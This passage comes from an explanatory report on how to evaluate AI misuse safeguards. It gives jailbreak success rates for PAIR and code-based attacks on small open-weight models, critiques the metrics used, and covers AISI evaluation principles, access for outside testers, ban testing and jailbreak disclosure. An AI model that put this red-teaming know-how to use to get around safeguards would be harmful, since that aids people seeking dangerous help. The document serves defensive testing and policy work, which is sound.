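They tested PAIR on 100 requests, using three versions of the attacker's instructions and one to three rounds of rewriting. On Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the best of the nine combinations succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%, for a VSM of 0.425. Union coverage was 88%. They also tried 36 settings of an attack based on an invented code, and the differences between settings were larger. On the same model, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the average was 16%, but every request succeeded under at least one setting. On Llama 3.1-8B, the best setting succeeded on only 17%,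 but union coverage was 43%.

Maple and colleagues conclude that a developer who patches against the best setting may leave many requests exposed to the others. This is probably right, but union coverage also counts extra tries. With three rounds of rewriting, PAIR's three sets of instructions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. Three unrelated attempts with those chances would succeed at least once on

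$$1-(0.47\times0.45\times0.31)\approx 93\%$$

of requests, which is more than the 88% observed. The increase from 69% therefore does not show that different instructions suit different requests. Running the best version three times would be a fairer comparison, and would also reveal how much the judge's accumulated false positives contributed.

The VSM also has a weakness, because its value depends on which settings the researcher includes. If two settings succeed 80% and 60% of the time, the VSM is 0.125. Adding two settings that never work raises it to 0.56, although the attack is no less dangerous. The full list of results is more informative than either summary. Maple and colleagues point out that publishing it takes little extra work, since researchers have often run the other settings already to choose the best one. They tested only small open-weight models, because running every combination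 on a leading closed model would be expensive.

Reports on patches should likewise give the result for each family. A patch that lowers the average success rate from 20% to 10% might have halved the rate for every family, or blocked half the families completely and left the rest unaffected.

### From test results to a release decision

Measurements like these help only if the developer has said in advance what they are for. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which actors they must stop, then lists the safeguards it plans to use. It gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and finally decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient.

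The list covers three kinds of safeguard. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep dangerous users out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Patching is a maintenance safeguard, so a developer following the principles would test the patching process itself. The evidence can include static tests, automated attacks and red-teaming, applied to one safeguard or to all of them together. AISI considers it important that outsiders either gather the evidence or assess the developer's evidence.

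AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template of questions for developers. A shared template makes it easier to notice what a company has left out. Agreeing on how good a result has to be is harder. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI asks which measurements and thresholds should decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and offers the safety case by Clymer and colleagues as one possible answer.

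A model needs more than one assessment, because companies offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. A patch that works in a company's own app may be missing for customers who use the model through another company's cloud service. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate report for each major way of deploying a model.

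### What gets in the way

Outsiders can run few of these tests without the developer's help. They usually don't know which safeguards surround a model, so they can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a classifier. They also can't compare a system before and after a patch once the developer has withdrawn the old version. Better access would make their tests more accurate, but it could expose trade secrets or help an attacker. AISI accepts that developers may have to withhold commercially sensitive details from some parties. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines how outsiders could get such access securely, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

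A developer could describe its sample size, budget and judge without revealing any attacks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that developers often explain little about how they test their models' biological capabilities. It says the danger of spreading harmful information may be part of the reason, but probably not all of it.

A system can also change during a test. If a tester attacks the old version on Monday and the patched one on Friday, a silent update on Wednesday could explain the whole difference. Ideally, the developer keeps both versions fixed until the test ends. If that is impossible, the tester can alternate between the versions and repeat a small set of unchanged requests every day. A sudden shift in the results for those requests would suggest that something else had changed. Testers should also record the result and time of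 every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own critique because the records from earlier studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

If a provider keeps banning testers' accounts, they spend their time opening new ones and the test reveals little about the other safeguards, but exempting them leaves out a defence that real attackers would face. Clymer and colleagues solve this by testing bans separately. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the system notifies them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. This gives them a reason to avoid detection, as a real attacker would. The size of the penalty depends on how long a second team takes to get a new account past the provider's identity checks. Some ways of getting an account are illegal, such as using a stolen identity, so experts have to estimate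 how much time those would save.

Deciding what to publish is the hardest problem. Other researchers can't fully check a result without the attacks behind it, but publishing working jailbreaks helps attackers and lets developers train their models on the test. Testers could publish the design, the budget and the result for each request, using codes to identify the requests, and give the attacks to a trusted third party who can check the claims.

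Someone still has to report jailbreaks to the developer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre consider bug bounties a useful way to deal with safeguard bypasses, much as disclosure programmes have made ordinary software more secure. But once a jailbreak is reported, the developer will patch it, and its family no longer counts as unseen. A tester who discovers that a left-out family gives serious help with a weapon has to report it immediately, rather than keep it secret for the experiment, and then find a replacement. Maintaining a good collection of unseen attacks therefore takes constant work and funding.
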